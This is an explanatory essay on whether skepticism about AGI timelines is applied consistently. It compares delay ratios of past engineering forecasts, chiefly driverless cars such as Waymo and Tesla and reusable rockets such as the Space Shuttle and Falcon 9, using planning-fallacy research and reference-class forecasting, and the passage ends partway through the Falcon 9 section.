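# Is skepticism about AGI timelines consistent? A comparison with driverless cars, reusable rockets and other engineering forecasts

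## What consistent skepticism would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, and the more useful ones give a probability for each year. Timelines range from a few years to many decades. Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust forecasts for any ambitious engineering project, given how often such projects finish late.

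Many people who doubt that AGI is near point to that record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noted in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that the promised dates for driverless cars kept slipping, and argued that AGI, which he considers much harder, must be even further away. *The AI Progress Paradox* groups AGI with self-driving cars and a cure for cancer as problems whose difficulty only gradually becomes apparent.

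The opposing complaint is that people hold AI to a harsher standard than they apply to rockets or cars. An engineer who promises a new rocket in five years is told it will take ten, while one who promises AGI in five years is told it will take a century or never happen. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, makes a related point without the comparison to rockets. It criticizes the stock reply that every exponential curve eventually flattens, which it accepts as true, because forecasters are bad at predicting when. The United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stop. Anyone who says that AI progress will halt below some level should therefore explain what will halt it.

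### Why projects run late

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take when they imagine its steps going to plan. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) explained it with the example of a building that opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. If a project has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to go to plan, all ten will go to plan only about 35% of the time.

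Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four still unfinished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted for the case in which everything went as badly as it could. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer (a correlation of 0.77), so an optimistic forecast can still be informative and worth correcting instead of discarding.

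Hofstadter's law is the joking rule that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for the rule. Douglas Hofstadter coined it in 1979 with computer chess in mind. People used to say a computer world champion was ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.) The law has some basis in psychology, since Kahneman and Tversky observed that people who add a margin for delays rarely add enough because they stay too close to the original date. In 2023 the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the law applies to trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured curve instead of listing steps, according to Oliver Habryka's summary in *AI Timelines*.

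The standard remedy is to ask how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team carried on and finished eight years later. The first guesses took the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the project itself. The expert's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast from the record of comparable projects, which are called the reference class.

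Choosing the reference class is hard because Flyvbjerg wants it broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these aims conflict. A publisher predicting a novel's sales could look at the same author's books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general, and get three different answers. For AGI, the candidates include large construction projects, new technologies and earlier predictions about AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in effect proposes another class, long-running trends. For a trend that nobody understands, its default forecast is that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which for AI means roughly seven more years. The essay therefore also takes an outside view, but its choice of class leads to a very different result.

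One could also object that AGI has no reference class. Flyvbjerg accepts that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as predicting when leukemia would be cured. But if AGI is too unusual to compare with driverless cars, then the lateness of driverless cars is no evidence that AGI will be late.

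Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution, which is to compare percentage cost overruns instead of costs. Projects in unrelated technologies may have costs with nothing in common, but their percentage overruns can be compared because an overrun mostly reflects how realistic the planning was. Percentage schedule overruns should be comparable for the same reason.

### The delay ratio, targets and medians

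The delay ratio, the common measure for all the cases below, is the time from the forecast to the event divided by the time the forecast allowed. If someone forecasts in 2010 that a machine will arrive in 2015, the forecast allows five years. If the machine arrives in 2020, it took ten years, so the ratio is 2. If it arrives in mid-2012, the ratio is 0.5.

Dividing the actual time by the predicted time lets us compare very different projects. Buehler and colleagues mention the Canadian transcontinental railway, which the government promised in 1871 to finish by 1881 and finished in 1885, a ratio of 1.4. The average thesis in their study was about three weeks late, compared with four years for the railway, but its ratio was slightly worse, at about 1.6. The Sydney Opera House had a ratio of roughly 2.7, since planners in 1957 expected to complete it early in 1963 and a scaled-down version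 opened in 1973.

An unfinished project gives only a lower bound on the ratio of actual to forecast time. If something forecast in 2016 for 2021 still hasn't happened by 2026, the ratio is at least 2, and that minimum rises by 0.2 with each further year. Leaving out unfinished or abandoned projects, such as those of the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up, would make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Short forecasts can also produce extreme ratios. A two-year delay gives a ratio of 3 for a one-year forecast but only 1.1 for a twenty-year forecast.

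Consistent skepticism also requires distinguishing missed targets from missed median forecasts. A target is a date that a builder aims for or announces, while a median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks success is as likely as not. When Elon Musk said in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017, he was announcing a target. Builders can have reasons to announce early dates regardless of what they believe. Flyvbjerg separates honest optimism from what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately distort their numbers to win approval and funding. A missed target may therefore be better evidence of a builder's incentives than of anyone's ability to forecast.

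A missed median is stronger evidence of miscalibration, but one miss proves little because a perfectly calibrated forecaster is late half the time. The evidence comes from the share of forecasts that are missed. If the students' best guesses were medians, about half of the theses should have been finished by the predicted date, but under 30% were.

Skeptics often use a third kind of date, "no earlier than" some year. Most of the forecasts Brooks reviews in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026) take this form. Delay can never falsify such a date, as Brooks acknowledges. He now considers his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expects to mark them as not wrong when the years arrive. These dates are useful warnings, but they cannot be used to calculate a delay ratio, and a skeptic who offers nothing else has not said how much delay to expect.

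### The test of consistency

To be consistent, a skeptic should apply the same discount to all projects that share the features associated with past delays, whether the discount is a proportion of extra time or a cut in probability. Anyone who gives AGI a larger or smaller discount must name a feature that justifies the difference. This rule also applies to the part of the discount that allows for "unknown unknowns", the obstacles a forecaster cannot name.

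Transport planners already work under a similar rule. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside-view estimate of risk should match the outside view unless very clear evidence shows why the risk is higher or lower. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments only on strong evidence that a project is better or worse than past ones, because each adjustment can reintroduce bias.

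The rule applies to both sides of the AGI dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable projects have a typical delay ratio of 2, and that a company predicts AGI in four years. The default estimate is then eight years. A skeptic who says forty is claiming a ratio of 10, and must explain why AGI's ratio would be five times the typical one. Someone who accepts the four-year forecast is claiming a ratio of 1, and must explain why AGI would arrive on time when comparable projects typically ran late. Either explanation has to be one that past cases can confirm or refute. "AI is different" is too vague for that, but the claim that forecasts extending a measured curve have run less late than forecasts listing steps would be an acceptable reason, if true.

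How far should a good reason move the estimate? Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between predictions of this kind and what later happened. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books average 4,000. If r is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. The invented class of projects has an average delay ratio of 2. If a forecaster is convinced that AGI will arrive exactly on schedule, a ratio of 1, the corrected ratio is 1.4 when r is 0.6. When r is 0.2 it is 1.8, so the forecaster's conviction barely changes the estimate. Nobody knows r for AGI, since no AGI forecast has yet come true, and Kahneman and Tversky presented the procedure as a suggestion that had not been systematically tested. Even without a value for r, the formula implies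 that a reason for departing from the record should count only to the extent that such reasons have led to accurate predictions before.

It also builds in caution, which people who expect AGI soon may find unfair. A forecaster who follows it will almost never predict an unprecedented event, and AGI might be one. Kahneman and Tversky replied that fallible forecasters can identify a few exceptional cases only by mislabelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. That answer is fair for a publisher with hundreds of books but weaker for a single event with very large consequences, where an error in one direction may do far more harm than an error in the other.

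Skeptics can also make less obvious mistakes. One is to double a median forecast that already allows for delay, which counts the same delay twice. Skeptics should therefore not apply a ratio derived from builders' targets to a careful forecaster's median. Another mistake is to assume that outsiders are neutral. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but overestimate other people's. Their subjects were predicting coursework, so the finding may not carry over to laboratories and their critics, but it does show that outsiders can be too pessimistic.

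Not all skeptics single out AI. In his 2026 review, Brooks applies the same caution to self-driving cars, household robots and human spaceflight, on the general grounds that outside events keep happening and usually delay new technology. His example is Blue Origin, which planned to expand its tourist flights to the edge of space but then paused them for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. His skepticism is consistent, at least in direction, but only dated forecasts and outcomes can show whether he is skeptical by the right amount.

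### What counts as arrival

A delay ratio can be calculated only if people agree on what counts as arrival, and for AGI they don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, lists several definitions. Some require a system that does most economically valuable work at human level. A stricter one requires a system that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "transformative AI" is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

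Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. In the first, capability, a system that can do the work exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, people build the system into widely used products and workflows. In the third, the transformation of society, the effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. The choice of question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

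The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this, because software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks attributes many badly wrong predictions to people confusing the time research takes with the time deployment takes.

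Consistent skepticism requires comparing technologies at the same stage. The first landing of a rocket booster demonstrates a capability, while cheap, routine reuse is deployment. Someone who dates driverless cars by their spread across a country, but AGI by the first success in a laboratory, will find cars slow and AI fast because the milestones differ, not because the technologies do. Each forecast therefore needs a resolution criterion, the exact condition that decides whether it came true. Even a careful forecaster may have to revise this criterion. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and he meant cars that drive entirely by themselves. By 2026 he had decided to count services in which remote staff can step in to help.

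## Driverless cars: forecasts from 2012 to 2026 and what happened

A Level 4 driverless car can carry passengers without a human driver within a limited area and in suitable weather, while a Level 5 car can do so wherever a person could drive. Brooks noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that no company claims to have reached Level 5. Many forecasters never specified a level, so scoring their forecasts involves some guesswork.

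The technology is older than the forecasts. Brooks was present in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometers per hour on an autobahn near Munich. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, later held three races. In 2004 the best vehicle covered less than 8 miles of a desert course more than 140 miles long. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a former air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, which was about 60 miles long. Google started its own car project in 2009 and hired several veterans of the races, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the team that won in 2007.

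### What the builders announced

The best-known forecasts came from people building the cars. Those in the table are all targets or public hopes, because none included a probability.

| Made | By | Target | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people riding within five years | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
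| 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | Driverless cars so plentiful by 2020 that his son needs no license | Not yet | At least 2 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Taxis without safety monitors in Austin, 2026 | At least 5 |
| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in a ride-hailing fleet in 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco, 2022 | About 2 |
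| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A million Teslas in 2020 that need nobody's attention | Tesla's taxi fleet passed a million miles in total, September 2026 | Over 4 |

The ratios depend on how strictly one reads each forecast. Brin does fairly well because he promised only that ordinary people could try the cars, and a service in a few suburbs satisfies that. If Musk's "complete autonomy" means driving anywhere, the Austin taxis don't satisfy it and his ratio is still rising.

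Musk made other promises of the same kind. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. Brooks answered the 2019 promise by predicting, correctly, that Tesla would have no driverless taxis on the last day of 2020. He counted only taxis that had no safety driver, took paying members of the public where they chose, and used ordinary streets. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla's service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November that it would double, which according to Brooks meant about 60 cars.

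Urmson's forecasts varied widely with the milestone. By 2019 he expected driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years", which Brooks took as a sign of how hard the problem was. But in interviews that a commenter collected under Brooks's post, Urmson also expected small deployments within five years and a fleet of tens of thousands of vehicles in the same period. Waymo, as Google renamed its project in 2016, was running small services by then, but its fleet fell short of his forecast. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that put the fleet at 3,600 or more in September 2026.

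Brooks also keeps a list of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, and he counts all eighteen as failures. He chose the list to illustrate the hype, and his standard is strict, since he doesn't accept a car as driverless if remote staff help it out of trouble. Still, if the executives had given honest median estimates, we would expect about half of the eighteen to have come true on time. The record fits Flyvbjerg's warning that builders have reasons to announce early dates.

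### Brooks's own dates

The "no earlier than" dates that Brooks published in January 2018 have mostly held up so far. He expected restricted driverless taxi services in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and the tenth city's service opened in February 2026. His date of no earlier than 2028 for 50 of the 100 biggest cities also looks likely to hold.

One of Brooks's dates was much too late. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", though he noted that remote staff still help the cars and that the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would. He had allowed at least fourteen years for something that, by his own account, took about seven.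 His skeptical forecasts were more accurate about how widely the technology would spread than about what it could do in one city.

### Christiano's bets

Early in 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet money at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. By mid-2017 his estimate was 50–60%, and by 2018 it had fallen below 50%.

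At even odds, someone who thinks an outcome has a 60% chance expects to gain only 20 cents per dollar staked on it. Christiano said he wanted to test a general principle rather than make a profit. The principle was that seven years is a long time and that people extrapolate too confidently from current limitations.

He lost. In July 2023 he thought only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly qualified. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was also carrying some members of the public in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix, and planned to expand to Miami, Nashville, Houston and Dallas. Its San Francisco service had a waitlist, and many customers could use it only at night and in half the city. A few months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and closed Cruise's taxi business at the end of 2024. If Cruise had survived, the tenth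 city might have come a year or more sooner.

Christiano later thought he should have said 30–40% on the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. He had given too little weight to the expert consensus, which he thought reflected real barriers that experts found hard to explain. But he considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, because so much depended on chance, including a pandemic that set back ride-hailing.

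His new median forecast was that members of the public would be able to hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities in about 2.5 years, or by January 2026. He had first typed two years and changed it within a minute, which he told readers to take as a sign that the number was not firm. He was also willing to repeat the original bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028.

Waymo operated in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. Miami became the sixth on 22 January 2026, when the company began admitting people from a waitlist of 10,000, as CBS News reported in *Waymo service begins in Miami starting Thursday* (2026). On 24 February it began service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) gives the total as ten. Riders in those four cities needed an invitation.

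The 2023 forecast counts only the 50 largest US cities by population, which excludes Orlando, so its tenth city was Nashville, where Waymo began inviting riders in April. But a waitlist arguably means that the public can't yet hail a car. Waymo dropped the waitlist in Miami and Orlando in April (Waymo, *Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026), in Nashville on 25 June and in Dallas on 4 August. Houston followed on 20 August and became the tenth city open to everyone. Without Orlando, the tenth came on 14 October, when Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026).

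The table gives the delay ratios for both forecasts, counting from mid-April 2016 and mid-July 2023.

| What counts as the tenth city | Date | Ratio, 2016 forecast | Ratio, 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of Waymo's cities, invitation enough | 24 February 2026 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| One of the 50 largest, invitation enough | April 2026 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Any of Waymo's cities, open to everyone | 20 August 2026 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
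| One of the 50 largest, open to everyone | 14 October 2026 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

The 2016 forecast therefore has a ratio of about 1.4 on any reading. This slightly understates Christiano's error, because he gave 60% by July 2023, so his median was somewhat earlier. His 2023 forecast was almost exactly right if an invitation is enough, and about nine months late on the reading closest to his words.

Some of the 2016 bets had a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes after allowing for bad weather. In 2023, Christiano's median forecast for meeting that condition was 3.5 years, or January 2027. That forecast will probably prove too early as well. The Texas services began in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026), while the city of Houston covers more than 600 square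 miles.

### How widespread the optimism was

Christiano's experience contradicts the common story that everybody expected driverless cars too soon. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought a probability of 50% was too high. The three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy, and people in the field tended to find even 30% excessive. In his view, the evidence for general over-optimism consists mostly of Musk's statements, vague headlines and high company valuations. The valuations need not reflect over-optimism, because an investor can reasonably pay a high price for a modest chance of a very large success.

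His sample was small and far from random, as he was looking for people to bet against, and people who agreed with him had no reason to take the other side. He also reported these conversations years later, from memory. But he had no obvious motive to invent skeptical experts, since their skepticism makes his own forecast look worse. Most likely, both accounts are true of different people, with executives announcing dates for their companies while many engineers privately thought such dates improbable.

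Winning the bet is not strong evidence of good judgment. Christiano's dozen bets all concerned the same event, so they count as one miss. He gave the event a 60% chance, and it didn't happen. He had therefore given the actual outcome a probability of 40%, while someone who had said 10% had given it 90%. This favors the 10% forecaster by a little over two to one. Against the 35% that Christiano later preferred, the ratio is only about 1.4 to one.

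The tenth city opened less than three years after the July 2023 deadline, which also counts against the more extreme skeptics. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 10% probability by the deadline would imply a median in the 2060s, whereas 35% would imply late 2027. That assumption is too crude because the technology was improving, so a real skeptic's median would have been earlier. But someone who was right about 2023 could still have been wrong by decades about when the tenth city would open.

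### Why the last failures take longest

The cars of 2007 could already handle most of what happens on an ordinary street. Brooks told a commenter in 2019 that average performance is a poor guide to performance in edge cases, the rare and odd situations, and that these were delaying deployment. Christiano similarly concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than he had guessed from outside the field.

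To be 95% confident that a car fails less often than once every N miles, its makers need about 3N miles of driving without a failure. If a car fails at random, on average once every N miles, its chance of driving m miles without a failure is e^(−m/N), which falls to 5% when m is about 3N.

The six finishers of the 2007 race drove about 360 miles in total. Even with no failures, that distance could have shown only that such cars fail less than once in 120 miles. Waymo estimated that typical human drivers covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, or one every 4.5 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a driverless car is at least as good, a company needs about 13.5 million miles without such a crash, more than 37,000 times what the six cars drove. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten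 times as many miles to confirm.

Engineers must also find the causes of failure before they can fix them, and the remaining causes become rarer as the car improves. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter a situation that occurs once per 1,000 miles about ten times a day, so engineers would soon have hundreds of examples. If a situation occurs once per 10 million miles, the fleet would encounter it about once every three years. If thousands of such rare situations account for the remaining failures, fixing any one of them hardly reduces the total number of failures.

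A company can learn faster once it grows past its first small deployments, because its cars meet rare situations more often. By June 2026 Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to meet that one-in-10-million situation every two or three weeks. This may partly explain why Waymo needed years for its first five metropolitan areas but only two months for the next five. Simulation can also supply examples, but only of situations that somebody has thought to simulate or that a car has already met.

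Brooks describes one such situation on his own street. A delivery truck was parked on a steep hill with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and repeatedly tried to squeeze past, apparently without detecting the driver working behind the load. Brooks walked toward the car three times to make it back away. He thinks a human driver would have understood the scene and turned around.

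Some rare events affect all the cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, stationary cars blocked intersections and Waymo paused the service. The calculation above assumes that failures are independent, so it does not account for events like this.

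The pandemic, the loss of Cruise and the need for permits all contributed to the delay, along with technical difficulty. California's regulator, for example, didn't approve Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento until August 2026.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as its next cities, as Hong reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). It provided 15 million rides in 2025 and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. That month its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year.

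That target looks ambitious. In September Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, according to Hubbard's analysis of official data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). This was a record, but only 8% above the previous peak in April. More than half of Waymo's cars are in California. If its cars elsewhere gave as many rides each, the national total was about 600,000 a week.

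In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may be growing faster than demand, or that Waymo may be preparing cars for new areas. Waymo is also far from profitable. Hong reports that Alphabet's division for Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

The safety record is good. Waymo compared its first 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas, and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. This is the company's own analysis, but the distance is now large enough to make the comparison meaningful. In California's official data, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting any contact however slight. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest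 rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures.

Waymo's cars still need help from remote staff. Hubbard reports that staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that cars needed such help every few miles. The official figure suggests that this was too pessimistic, unless staff also answer many requests while the cars are moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's need for remote staff is growing with the miles it drives.

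Tesla is much further behind. In January 2026 Brooks judged that it was not on a path to becoming a real service, because paying customers in Austin still rode with a safety monitor. By August the monitors seemed to be gone (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). Tesla said in July that its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By the rule of three, that distance can show only that notable incidents happen less than once in about 127,000 miles, which is far short of the human record for serious crashes. In September the total passed a million miles (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026), a distance Waymo covers in two days. In October Tesla had 34 cars for its whole Houston zone, by the count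 in Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

No company is close to offering a car that can drive anywhere. Waymo's cars stay inside mapped zones, although these are growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions made within a single week in October. Freeways are still difficult enough that Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and returned gradually from the end of July. Snow is largely untried. Waymo began admitting riders in Denver in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), so its first winter with paying passengers in a snowy city is only beginning. The early forecasters mostly had in mind a car that a family could own and send wherever it liked, but Brooks points out that "self-driving car" has since come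 to mean a taxi.

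## Reusable rockets: the Space Shuttle, Falcon 9 and Starship

Milestones for reusable rockets are easier to date than those for driverless cars, because reaching orbit, landing and flying again each happen on a particular day. It is much harder to say when reuse began to save money, if it ever did.

Until 1981, every rocket that reached orbit flew only once. A typical rocket has two stages. The lower one, the booster, pushes the vehicle through the thick part of the atmosphere and drops away after a few minutes. The upper stage then carries the payload to orbit. Throwing both away looks wasteful, since propellant usually accounts for less than 1% of the price of a launch.

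Weight makes rockets hard to reuse. SpaceX's Falcon 9 weighs about 549 tonnes at liftoff and can put about 23 tonnes into low orbit, or 4% of that weight. The legs, heat shields and spare propellant needed for the return reduce this payload. Each kilogram added to the upper stage reduces it by a full kilogram, while each kilogram added to the booster reduces it by only a fraction of one. The upper stage also has to return from low orbit, where it moves at 7.8 kilometers per second, whereas a Falcon booster separates at roughly 2. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram returning from orbit has to shed about 15 times as much energy as a kilogram of the booster.

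### The Space Shuttle

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. NASA had to persuade budget officials that the Shuttle would save money, and the savings depended on flying very often. NASA planned about 580 flights between 1979 and 1990, nearly 50 a year, at about $10.5 million each.

NASA expected the Space Shuttle's first flight to orbit in 1978. Columbia made that flight in April 1981, a delay ratio of about 1.4, the same as the Canadian railway's. Columbia flew again seven months later, so NASA had built a reusable spacecraft without an especially long delay.

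By the end of 1990 the Shuttle had flown 38 times instead of the projected 580. Its best year was 1985, with nine flights, and it flew 135 times in all before NASA retired it in 2011. That year, Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly estimated in *Nature* that the average cost per flight was about $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars. This was more than 20 times the projected $10.5 million, which is roughly $55 million in 2010 dollars. Part of the gap arises because the projection covered only the extra cost of each flight, while Pielke and Byerly spread the whole program's running costs over the flights. But NASA's later figure of about $450 million per mission was still eight times the projection.

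Much of the trouble came from the work between flights. About 31,000 silica tiles, each cut to its own shape and glued on, protected Columbia from the heat of re-entry. After every flight, technicians inspected the tiles by hand, replaced the damaged ones and waterproofed the rest again. NASA had specified main engines that could fly 55 times between overhauls, but for most of the program crews removed all three after each flight to check them. The plan allowed 160 working hours to prepare an orbiter for its next launch. NASA's shortest gap between two launches of the same orbiter was 54 days, in late 1985.

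Slow preparation raised the cost of each flight because most of the program's expenses were fixed. The cost of a flight is F/n + v, where F is the annual cost of keeping the staff and facilities, n is the number of flights a year and v is the extra cost of each flight. Suppose, for illustration, that F is $3 billion and v is $100 million. With the same vehicle, a flight then costs $160 million at 50 flights a year and about $770 million at 4.5 a year, the Shuttle's actual average.

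The economic case was also circular, because flights had to be frequent to be cheap, and had to be cheap to attract enough customers to be frequent. In 1986 Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Shuttle didn't fly again for 32 months, and the government took most commercial satellites off it.

A delay ratio cannot describe this failure, because the Shuttle never reached 50 flights a year. Someone who added 40% to every date in the 1972 plan would have been right about when the Shuttle would fly but badly wrong about its economics. Forecasts about AGI can fail in the same way if a system can do the work but costs too much to run.

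### Falcon 9 and its doubters

SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, first tried to recover boosters with parachutes. The boosters on the first two Falcon 9 flights, in 2010, broke up before the parachutes could open. In September 2011 Musk announced that both stages would instead fly back and land on their engines. Most of the Falcon milestones for which SpaceX forecast a date took at least twice as long as forecast.

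| Made | Forecast | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Falcon Heavy, a larger version with three boosters, flies in 2013 | February 2018 | 2.5 |
| March 2013 | A booster lands back at the launch site by mid-2014 | December 2015 | 2.2 |
| April 2016 | A recovered booster flies again by June | March 2017 | About 4 |
| May 2018 | The same booster flies twice within 24 hours in 2019 | Shortest gap still nine days in March 2025 | At least 4 |

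SpaceX practiced landing boosters on flights that customers had already paid for, so it could experiment at little extra cost once a booster had done its job. In September 2013 a booster relit its engines on the way down but spun out of control. In April 2014 one slowed to a hover over the Atlantic before falling in. In January 2015 another ran out of hydraulic fluid for its steering fins and crashed on a floating platform. That April, one came down upright but tipped over. On 21 December 2015 a booster landed intact at Cape Canaveral, and on 30 March 2017 SpaceX launched one that had landed the previous April.

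SpaceX's rivals mostly questioned whether reuse was worthwhile, not when it would come. In 2013 Richard Bowles, a sales director at the European launch company Arianespace, told a conference in Singapore that SpaceX was selling a dream. In December 2014 European governments approved Ariane 6, a new single-use rocket. The French space agency began studying a reusable stage soon afterwards, but Ariane 6 went ahead unchanged. United Launch Alliance (ULA), the main American rival, announced in 2015 that it would recover only the engines of its next rocket, by parachute and helicopter. As late as April 2020 its chief executive, Tory Bruno, said that landing whole boosters would break even at a fleet average of about ten flights per booster, and that nobody was anywhere close.

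Bruno's figure came from a reasonable calculation. Let b be the booster's share of the cost of a launch that throws everything away, and r the cost of recovering and refurbishing it, as a share of the same total. Let p be the fraction of the normal payload that the rocket can still carry when it saves fuel for the landing. If each booster flies n times, a launch costs (1 − b) + b/n + r. Reuse lowers the cost per kilogram when that sum is smaller than p, which means:

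n > b / (b + p − 1 − r)

Musk has put b at about 0.6. In 2020 he replied to Bruno that reuse reduced the payload by less than 40% and that recovery and refurbishment came to less than 10%, so SpaceX was about even after two flights and ahead after three. With his upper limits, p = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the formula gives six flights to break even, not two. But on flights to low orbit, Falcon 9 still carries about 77% of its full payload, which brings the number down to just over two. If the satellite is light enough to fit anyway, the lost capacity doesn't matter and reuse saves money by the second flight.

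The break-even point depends heavily on p and r. With r = 0.1, a booster breaks even at three flights if p is 0.7, at ten if p is 0.56, and never if p is 0.5. The cost of refurbishment matters as much. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2017 that refurbishing the first reused booster had cost substantially less than half the price of a new one. At exactly half, r would be 0.3, and even with 77% of the payload, a booster would need almost nine flights to break even. An engineer who remembered the Shuttle's engines therefore had good reason to put the break-even point near ten flights.

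The assumption that these conditions would last was wrong. Falcon boosters return slowly enough to need no tiles, and SpaceX repeatedly redesigned them to cut the work between flights, which fell from about four months for the first reused booster to nine days for the fastest. One booster reached its tenth flight in May 2021, a year after Bruno's remark. By December 2025 another had flown 32 times.

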